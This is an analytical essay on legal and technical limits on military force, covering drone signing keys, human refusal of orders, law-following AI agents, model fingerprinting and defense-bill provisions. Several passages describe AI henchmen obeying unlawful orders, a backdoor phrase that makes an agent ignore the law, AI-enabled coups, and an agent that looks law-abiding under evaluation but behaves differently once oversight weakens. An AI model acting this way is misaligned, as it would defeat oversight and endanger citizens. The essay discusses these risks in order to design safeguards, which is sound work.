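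A ministry that holds the signing key for its drones can remove a software limit on them in an evening. The Columbia-class submarine's limit of 16 missile tubes is much harder to undo because the tubes are built into the hull. If a court or a manufacturer holds the signing key, the strength of a software limit depends on whether the keyholder will refuse requests to remove it.

The political theorist Jon Elster once used Ulysses to explain constitutions, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to doubt the comparison. He argued that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others rather than themselves. In 1689, for example, Parliament was binding the king. This helps explain how limits on force can work, because a legislature can restrain a president who has no self-control if it has some way to make him comply.

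The legal scholar Frederick Schauer considers it unrealistic to expect officials to impose constitutional limits on themselves when they believe in a policy. A constitution sometimes forbids wise policies as well as foolish ones, and an official who sincerely believes that a strike will save lives is badly placed to judge whether the constitution forbids it. Schauer concludes that courts should have the final word on what the constitution means. Levinson would point out that this still requires people who are willing to obey the court.

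### The people who carry out an order

A government may need only a president and a lawyer to reinterpret a limit on force, but it needs many more people to act on the new interpretation. Soldiers and officials have no formal vote on the law, but they can refuse an order, report it or carry it out slowly, and if enough of them refuse, the government can't breach the limit.

Refusing orders to use force works best when many people do it. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, several military commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing to enforce martial law, but his refusal did not spread. The leadership replaced and imprisoned him, and his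 army took part in the killing of protesters that June.

Automation reduces the number of people who have to comply. Suppose each of the 1,000 drones needs its own operator, and one operator in ten would carry out a plainly unlawful order. The executive can find about 100 willing operators and fly 100 drones. If technology then lets one operator control 100 drones, ten operators can fly the whole fleet, and the executive can pick the most compliant ten out of 1,000. About 900 operators would still refuse, but their refusal would no longer ground any drones.

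Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which AI surpasses human experts and can replace soldiers, civil servants and engineers. Even dictators have always needed other people, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been one of the main checks on power. A leader whose fully autonomous forces obeyed only him could seize power without persuading anybody. He would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not or did not intervene.

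Replacing soldiers with machines also weakens written laws. Parliament's annual vote on military discipline gave it power over the Crown because the Crown needed soldiers and feared mutiny. A fleet of autonomous drones has no mutineers to court-martial, so its owner would lose much less if such a law expired.

A leader's supporters have their own reason to resist automation. Myerson (2008) notes in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that leaders are tempted to cheat the people who helped them into office. A leader can make his promises credible by organizing his supporters so that they could jointly bring him down. Generals lose that leverage if he no longer needs their troops. But they would have to object before the troops were fully replaced, and each would be safer if the others objected too.

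### Autonomous Warfare Command

The US military is still far from a force without people. But on September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to speed the adoption of robotic weapons. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. The project's leaders want the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7. According to Vincent, the aim is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

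The plans show that the Pentagon wants unmanned weapons in large numbers, but not that it intends to remove operators, and one of the project's deadlines concerns new career fields for people who work with robots. Most unmanned weapons still have crews, who operate them remotely. The crews' power to refuse depends mainly on how many drones each person controls. The command has a reason to raise that number because its mission is to build "scalable" and "cost-effective" forces, and a cheap drone becomes expensive if it needs its own trained crew.

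A single headquarters could also reduce the number of senior officers who can object. Forethought recommends spreading control over fully autonomous weapons, either by putting small groups of them under junior officers or by requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. The new command would not necessarily conflict with this, because its stated mission is mostly to build and integrate unmanned forces, and it need not command all the drones it develops in battle.

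### Machines that refuse

If machines replace people in the chain of command, perhaps they could also take on the duty to disobey illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work be designed to refuse them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen," which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the user's interests. Unlike a human subordinate, who may fear prison, an AI henchman has no such fear and obeys the law only to keep its user out of trouble.

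*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in a 2024 case on presidential immunity. In the example, a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human members of the team would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune, but AI henchmen might carry out the order.

Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read statutes and cases directly. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Congress could refuse to fund government AI agents that have not passed a test of whether they follow the law.

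They also consider banning government use of AI agents outright, but are skeptical because agents could improve public services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might not hold back.

Forethought likewise recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. For weapons, it also recommends precautions such as buying AI from several independent suppliers and giving people a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. More tentatively, it suggests a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, which would be easier to check than a general duty to obey the law.

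But a trained refusal is itself a technical limit, and whoever holds the model's weights can train it away. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes the agent ignore the law. The executive could also deploy a version that was never trained to refuse.

Replacing many human operators with copies of one model can also make refusal all-or-nothing. If 1,000 operators each independently have a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 drones are controlled by copies of a model that all react alike, and the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 90 percent chance that every drone will carry out the order. A model that reliably refused would do better than people, since all 1,000 drones would stay on the ground, but its owner could remove that refusal from the whole fleet by changing one model.

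Testing may not settle whether an AI agent will reliably refuse to break the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that law-following AI is legally workable because the law, for instance in Spain, already recognizes some entities that have duties without being full legal persons. Its technical feasibility is more doubtful, because an agent might appear law-abiding in an evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens.

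Someone must also decide whose reading of the law the agent should follow. If it treats the Justice Department's legal opinions as authoritative, as executive officials normally do, the department could change the behavior of every drone at once by issuing a single memo declaring that a bombing campaign does not count as "hostilities", and no operator would be left to doubt it. If the agent relies on its own reading, the people who train it acquire a kind of veto over the commander in chief. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but the Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of executive power.

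Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they are still worthwhile because many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is a good argument for putting the refusals in place early, though it is less reassuring about a leader who has already decided to break the limit.

### Breaches that nobody sees

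People can defend a limit only if they know someone is removing it. A recorded vote to repeal a statute gives opponents something to dispute, as did President Trump's letter declaring that hostilities with Iran had ended. But if an engineer changes the required number of signatures from three to zero, citizens may learn of it only after a strike, if at all. In the game, each group then stays home because it has seen no breach, or because it doubts that the other group has.

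Law is not always this visible. The Justice Department's 2002 opinion on torture stayed secret until the press obtained it in 2004, and a president can keep orders to military commanders secret for decades. Law's advantage is therefore clearest when a limit is repealed and weaker when it is reinterpreted. Even a public breach may not unite people against the president if the president's party expects to benefit from it, as the farmers may when the ruler attacks only the merchants.

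Engineers can make software changes easier to detect. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as its training ends. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole file, and altering even one of the model's weights will almost certainly change it. If the legislature, a court and an inspector each keep a copy of the fingerprint, they can check later whether anyone has tampered with the model. The model can stay unpublished, because the fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Forethought also wants trusted outsiders to review logs of how people use the most sensitive systems, and the public to see redacted versions.

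A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not why. If a drone fleet receives new software every few days, each update would set off an alarm unless inspectors had a list of approved versions to compare against. They would also need an accurate reading from the drone, since altered software could report the old fingerprint. A separate security chip could take the reading, or an inspector could take it by hand on drones chosen at random. If 5 percent of a fleet of 1,000 drones have been altered, an inspector who checks 60 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

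The executive could respond by locking the inspectors out. But a law can require a signed report every week and treat a missing one as a breach. People can recognize a missing report as easily as a missing signature, and they can act on it without understanding the software.

Public logs of this kind already protect the web. Companies issue certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real google.com, and a dishonest or careless issuer could help an impostor. Issuers now record certificates in public logs designed to let outsiders detect deleted or altered entries. In September 2015, Google discovered from these logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. After further lapses came to light, Google and other browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs exposed the breach, but Symantec faced consequences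 because it depended on the browser makers and they were willing to act. A defense ministry depends on its legislature for money, so a log of its drone software would restrain it only if legislators were willing to withhold that money.

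## Does combining legal and technical limits make removal harder?

Version C of the drone example combines legal and technical limits, so getting around one leaves the other in place. Lawyers who reinterpret the statute still can't supply a missing signature, and an unapproved strike remains illegal even if engineers rewrite the software to allow it. But the second limit adds much less protection if the same people can lift both.

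### Counting version C

A state can combine legal and technical limits in three main ways. With independent limits, the law forbids the conduct, the technology blocks it, and no single office can remove both. With a mandated lock, the law requires the technology or punishes tampering with it, but only the technology restricts firing. With shared control, whoever can lift one limit can lift the other. For example, a statute might let the president set the number of approvals needed to fire by order, while a ministry that answers to the president holds the drones' signing key.

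| Version C | Who must act before the first unapproved strike | People | People the president cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent limits | President, lawyer, programmer, two outside signers, commander, operator | 7 | 2 |
| Mandated lock | President, lawyer, two engineers, commander, operator | 6 | 0 |
| Shared control | President, two engineers, commander, operator | 5 | 0 |

The count of seven applies if the signing key is split among five institutions and any three of them can sign together. The programmer signs for the ministry, so the other two signatures must come from outside the executive.

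If the law requires the lock, a lawyer is added to the five people needed in version B, but two engineers willing to break the law can install the update without a legal opinion. The law gives engineers a good reason to refuse, but the ministry can look for others. Under shared control, the president can legally cut the number of approvals from three to zero, so the statute doesn't add a lawyer or anyone else to the people needed.

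Combining limits reliably increases the number of people needed to remove them only if the limits are independent, and even then the number depends on the easiest route. If one technician can fit new boards to a few drones in an afternoon, the programmer and both outside signers are no longer needed. The president then needs only a lawyer, a technician, a commander and an operator, which brings the total, including the president, back to five.

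The statute and the software also share a weakness. The same three approvals satisfy both, so an executive needs only three compliant officials. Outside control of the signing key also helps with this, provided it covers the list of officials whose signatures count. A president who dismissed the inspector would then need two outside institutions to enroll the replacement's key.

### Ten years of risk

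Suppose, for illustration, that a legal limit has a 10 percent chance of being removed each year and a software limit has a 20 percent chance. Over ten years, the chance of removal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, for the legal limit and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, for the software limit.

| Arrangement | Chance that no limit is in force at some point in ten years |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 89% |
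| Law alone | 65% |
| Both, independent, never restored | 58% |
| Both, independent, each restored by the end of the following year | 35% |
| Both, independent, each restored within the same year | 18% |
| Both, under shared control | 65% |

If nobody ever restores a lost limit, adding software to the law lowers the ten-year risk of losing both only from 65 to 58 percent, because each will probably fall at some point in that time, even if in different years. If defenders always restore a lost limit within the year, both have to fall in the same year. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent a year, which comes to 18 percent over ten years. A second limit therefore helps mainly by giving people time to repair the first.

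Under shared control, the office that removes the law then orders the software change, so the risk is the same 65 percent as for the law alone. Control can also be shared less obviously, since a legislature could repeal the statute and order every keyholder to sign new software in the same bill. The two limits in version C may therefore both depend on Congress, even if they are independent of the president.

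A mandated lock needs a different calculation because only the software blocks the shot. Suppose the law deters enough tampering to cut the software's yearly risk of removal from 20 percent to 5 percent for as long as the law lasts. The chance of removal within ten years then falls from 89 to about 62 percent. This gain depends entirely on the assumption that the executive fears punishment for tampering with its own drones.

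The low figure of 18 percent also assumes that the two risks are unrelated, but a war would raise both. Suppose one year in ten brings a crisis in which the law has a 55 percent chance of being removed and the software a 65 percent chance, compared with 5 and 15 percent in a calm year. The average yearly risks are still 10 and 20 percent, but the chance that both are removed in the same year at some point in the decade roughly doubles, to 35 percent. This problem affects limits on force more than most other limits, because governments want to remove the legal and technical ones for the same reason at the same time.

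### The Senate's defense bill

The US Senate came close to trying a mandated lock in 2026. In June its Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill that lists features autonomous weapons must have. According to the Arms Control Association, operators must be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or shut them down. The weapons must also have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A separate repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

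These features would mostly restrain the machine and help its operators. An off switch lets an operator stop a drone that has picked the wrong target, but it doesn't stop a government that wants that target hit. The records could do more to restrain the government, because investigators could use them to reconstruct a strike if the Pentagon hands them over.

The Pentagon would buy the weapons, hold most of the means to change them and run the tests. Its operational test office would judge whether the weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. The executive can weaken this kind of requirement without changing its text by leaving too few people to check compliance.

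The wording may also leave room for argument. The committee took substantial portions of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which calls for such features only "to the maximum extent practicable." If a similar phrase reached the final law, the Pentagon would be the first to decide what is practicable. Most of the committee's language follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which sorts autonomous weapons into two levels by whether a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life, or a moderate to high risk. Someone in the department would have to assign each weapon to a level, so a lenient classification could have some of the same effect as a waiver.

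The effect on actual waivers is unclear. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver process in Directive 3000.09. They also compare it with the less detailed House version, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force by autonomous systems. Those procedures would make it harder for a commander to blame the software after a bad strike.

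The Senate draft also bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) had proposed a similar ban in March, arguing that some command decisions are too consequential for machines. As described, the ban is a legal limit with no technical enforcement. It might still last, because it leaves the president's power to order a launch intact. It does not cover AI that picks nuclear targets, which a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. A president could therefore still be asked to approve a strike that AI had planned.

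None of this appears to be law yet. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, and as of early December there is no public sign of a final one.

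### Laws that protect locks

Copyright law has combined legal and technical limits for much longer. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and selling tools to do so. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that unscrambled DVDs. Film studios won a court order against a magazine that had posted it, but other people kept copies online. A Norwegian court acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, a teenager who had helped write the program.

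The law worked better against companies. In 2009 a federal judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer, and the company gave up the product the next year. An established company has assets and an address, so it has to take a court order seriously. The technical lock was no stronger against RealNetworks than against anyone else, so it was the law that stopped the sale.

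A similar law might restrain a defense ministry, which also has assets and can be located, but the copyright act exempts authorized intelligence, security and investigative work by government employees and contractors. Congress was protecting copyright owners from their customers and did not want to stop its own agencies from breaking digital locks.

The ban on tampering with vehicle emission controls is a closer match for the drones, because the person who wants the limit gone owns the machine. The Clean Air Act makes it illegal to remove or disable the controls, or to sell parts that do so. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that people had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over roughly the previous decade, about 15 percent of the diesel trucks originally built with such controls. The rest still had theirs, though many of their owners may never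 have wanted to remove them.

A truck owner usually needs someone else's software or parts to defeat the emissions controls, so the government can penalize the sellers. A ministry with its own engineers doesn't need to buy from anyone. It is more like Volkswagen, which wrote software that made its diesel cars detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software by the time regulators exposed it in 2015.

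Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years because the company controlled what the inspectors measured. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars with portable equipment on board. Regulators pursued the company, which pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The required emissions controls had failed completely, but the law could still be enforced because neither the researchers nor the regulators answered to Volkswagen. A ministry that evaded the technical limits on its own drones would face inspectors and prosecutors from the same government. The Clean Air Act, like the copyright act, also has an exemption the state can use, which allows the Environmental Protection Agency to exempt new vehicles for reasons of national security.

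### Limits built into chips

Governments may soon require technical limits in the chips that run AI. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

In a fairly simple location check, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but can't easily make it look closer.

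Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, strongly objected to building outside controls into its products. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden access route or remote off switch would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. He compared an off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because a few days earlier China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained such features.

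Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole the controlling key could disable many chips at once. It is weaker against a location check, which only measures how long a reply takes. Nvidia later developed optional location software for its customers, but a smuggler would presumably not install it.

The bill targets foreign buyers and smugglers, so it offers little evidence about whether a chip could restrain the government that required it. Aarne and Petrie's design for chips that enforce agreed rules is more ambitious because it could bind the state itself. But if that state's commerce department wrote the rules and also held the keys to update them, the same department would control both the legal and technical limits, and the chips would add almost nothing to the law.

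### Who holds the keys

Reber cited an earlier attempt to build government access into hardware, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Each chip had a secret key that would let police with legal authorization listen to the phone's calls. The government planned to split each key into two parts held by separate agencies, so that neither could use it alone.

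The administration chose two executive branch agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and an office in the Treasury. The split could stop one corrupt clerk from listening to calls but could do very little to stop a president, who could replace the heads of both departments. To bind the president, the administration could have given one part to a court. The plan failed for other reasons, including poor sales and a flaw that let users block police access.

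A troop provision in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a similar weakness. It would stop the Pentagon from spending money on certain troop cuts in Europe until the head of European Command and the defense secretary had each "independently" certified them. But the commander takes orders from the secretary, and the president can remove them both. Requiring two certifications does force the commander to put an opinion on record. A general who disagrees can refuse to sign and make it politically damaging for the president to find a replacement.

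So the institutions that hold the keys should not answer to one another or to the same superior. They also need budgets that the executive can't cut, so they can keep the specialists who check the software.

### Delay, seals and reports

A better idea in the troop provision is to keep the money blocked for 90 days after the certifications arrive. Congress would have three months to hold hearings or change the law before the first soldier left. A delay gives people who want to keep a limit time to act, though it doesn't increase the number of people needed to remove it. The probability example suggests that this time is the main value of having two limits.

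Designers could program the drones to reject any update that loosens the approval rule until 30 days after the signers have published it. An update that tightens the rule could take effect at once, since a mistake in that direction is easier to reverse. The drones would need a clock that the ministry couldn't set forward, such as one set by a time signal that the outside keyholders also sign. The delay should also cover changes to the list of approved officials, because otherwise the executive could get around it by replacing them.

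Delay is useful only if people can tell when someone tries to get around it, so the drones also need seals or sensors that show whether anyone has opened them. International nuclear inspectors have long relied on this method. The International Atomic Energy Agency had put seals and cameras on a reactor and other facilities that North Korea had agreed to shut down. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

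The seals worked, since other governments learned of the breach within days. Those governments had nearly four years to stop the test but failed. Tamper evidence is more useful inside a state whose legislature and courts can act against the executive.

A duty to report removal does the same for changes that leave no broken seal. The Pentagon already has to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives the review of an autonomous weapon. Basumallik and colleagues found that the notice must give the waiver's expected duration, but the law doesn't require another notice if the Pentagon extends the waiver. A six-month waiver could therefore run for years without a second notice. The researchers recommend requiring an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular reports on waivers with no expected end.

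The Senate draft would create a much faster reporting duty for AI suppliers. It covers contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years, or that use models from such companies. They would have to report known or suspected tampering, including unauthorized changes to safety filters and monitoring systems, and would have 72 hours to do so when it poses an acute national security risk.

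The tampering provision sends reports to the defense secretary, who would learn within days if a thief altered a safety filter. But if the secretary asks the supplier to remove the filter and the supplier agrees, the change is authorized, and the provision doesn't require anyone to tell Congress. To protect against removal by the owner, the reporting duty would have to cover authorized removals, and the reports would have to go to someone who did not order the change. The waiver rule meets the second requirement by sending notice to Congress, but it allows 30 days after the waiver to do so. Requiring a report 30 days before a removal takes effect would also delay the removal.

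### When the combination does harm

A combined system can make people too confident. A legislator who knows that every drone has an off switch may ask fewer questions about who controls it. Robert McNamara believed the Minuteman locks worked, so he had no reason to check the codes. Official reviews can also leave out the systems that matter most. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Congress defined these as systems with at least 500 users a year. The deadline would not apply to a powerful planning tool with 40 users, but the existence of the review might still reassure everyone else.

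An operator who has lost contact with a drone in combat can't switch it off. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, grants that autonomy is most useful when an enemy has cut communications. It argues that this is also when AI models are most fragile and a human fail-safe is hardest to provide. A drone with an off switch will satisfy a law that requires one, even if the switch is useless where the drone will fight.

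Combining legal and technical limits can also make mistakes harder to correct, because fixing a bad rule means changing both the law and the software. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules Congress writes for autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years. That would force legislators to revisit the rules, but it would also let a minority of senators end them by blocking renewal.

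A better compromise is to let the technical details expire but keep the basic rule, because the details go out of date. The Senate draft, for example, would require the Pentagon to switch to quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031. If the drone statute named today's signature method, Congress would have to amend it before the fleet could switch. A statute that required "three valid signatures" could leave the method to a technical standard that engineers revise every few years. The outside keyholders would still have to approve the new software, so the ministry could not use the change of method to remove the check.

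If an enemy kills three of the five officials, both the statute and the software block a defensive strike. The simplest remedy is to give each official two deputies whose keys are already enrolled, and to count only one signature per office. Commanders would probably still want an exception for attacks that leave no time to reach three people.

Suppose the exception lets any two officials release 20 drones for 24 hours. The defense minister and the senior military commander could then release them together, and the president can dismiss both. For a strike that needs only 20 drones, the exception would remove every outside check. Requiring at least one of the two signatures to come from the judge, the committee chair or the inspector would restore an outside check. The Senate draft has an exception for a similar problem. It requires 120 days' notice before the Pentagon reduces its forces in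 a NATO country, unless the president needs those forces at once for military action. The president can use this exception easily, but not in secret, because it requires sending Congress a report under the War Powers Resolution.

The hardest objection to answer is that a state can compel the people who hold the keys. The FBI openly tried to compel Apple in 2016, and Apple could contest the order in public. Other governments can do this secretly. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup protection to new users in Britain, but British law barred it from discussing whether it had received an order. A keyholder under such an order could not carry out a duty to report.

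The drone statute could declare secrecy orders against keyholders invalid and bar courts from forcing them to sign. But a legislature that wanted to remove the limit could repeal those protections first and then compel the signatures. The keyholders could prevent this by destroying their shares of the signing key. If three of the five did so, nobody could sign new software, even under compulsion. That would also stop anyone from repairing a flaw in the drones, so the ministry would soon have a good military reason to replace all 1,000.
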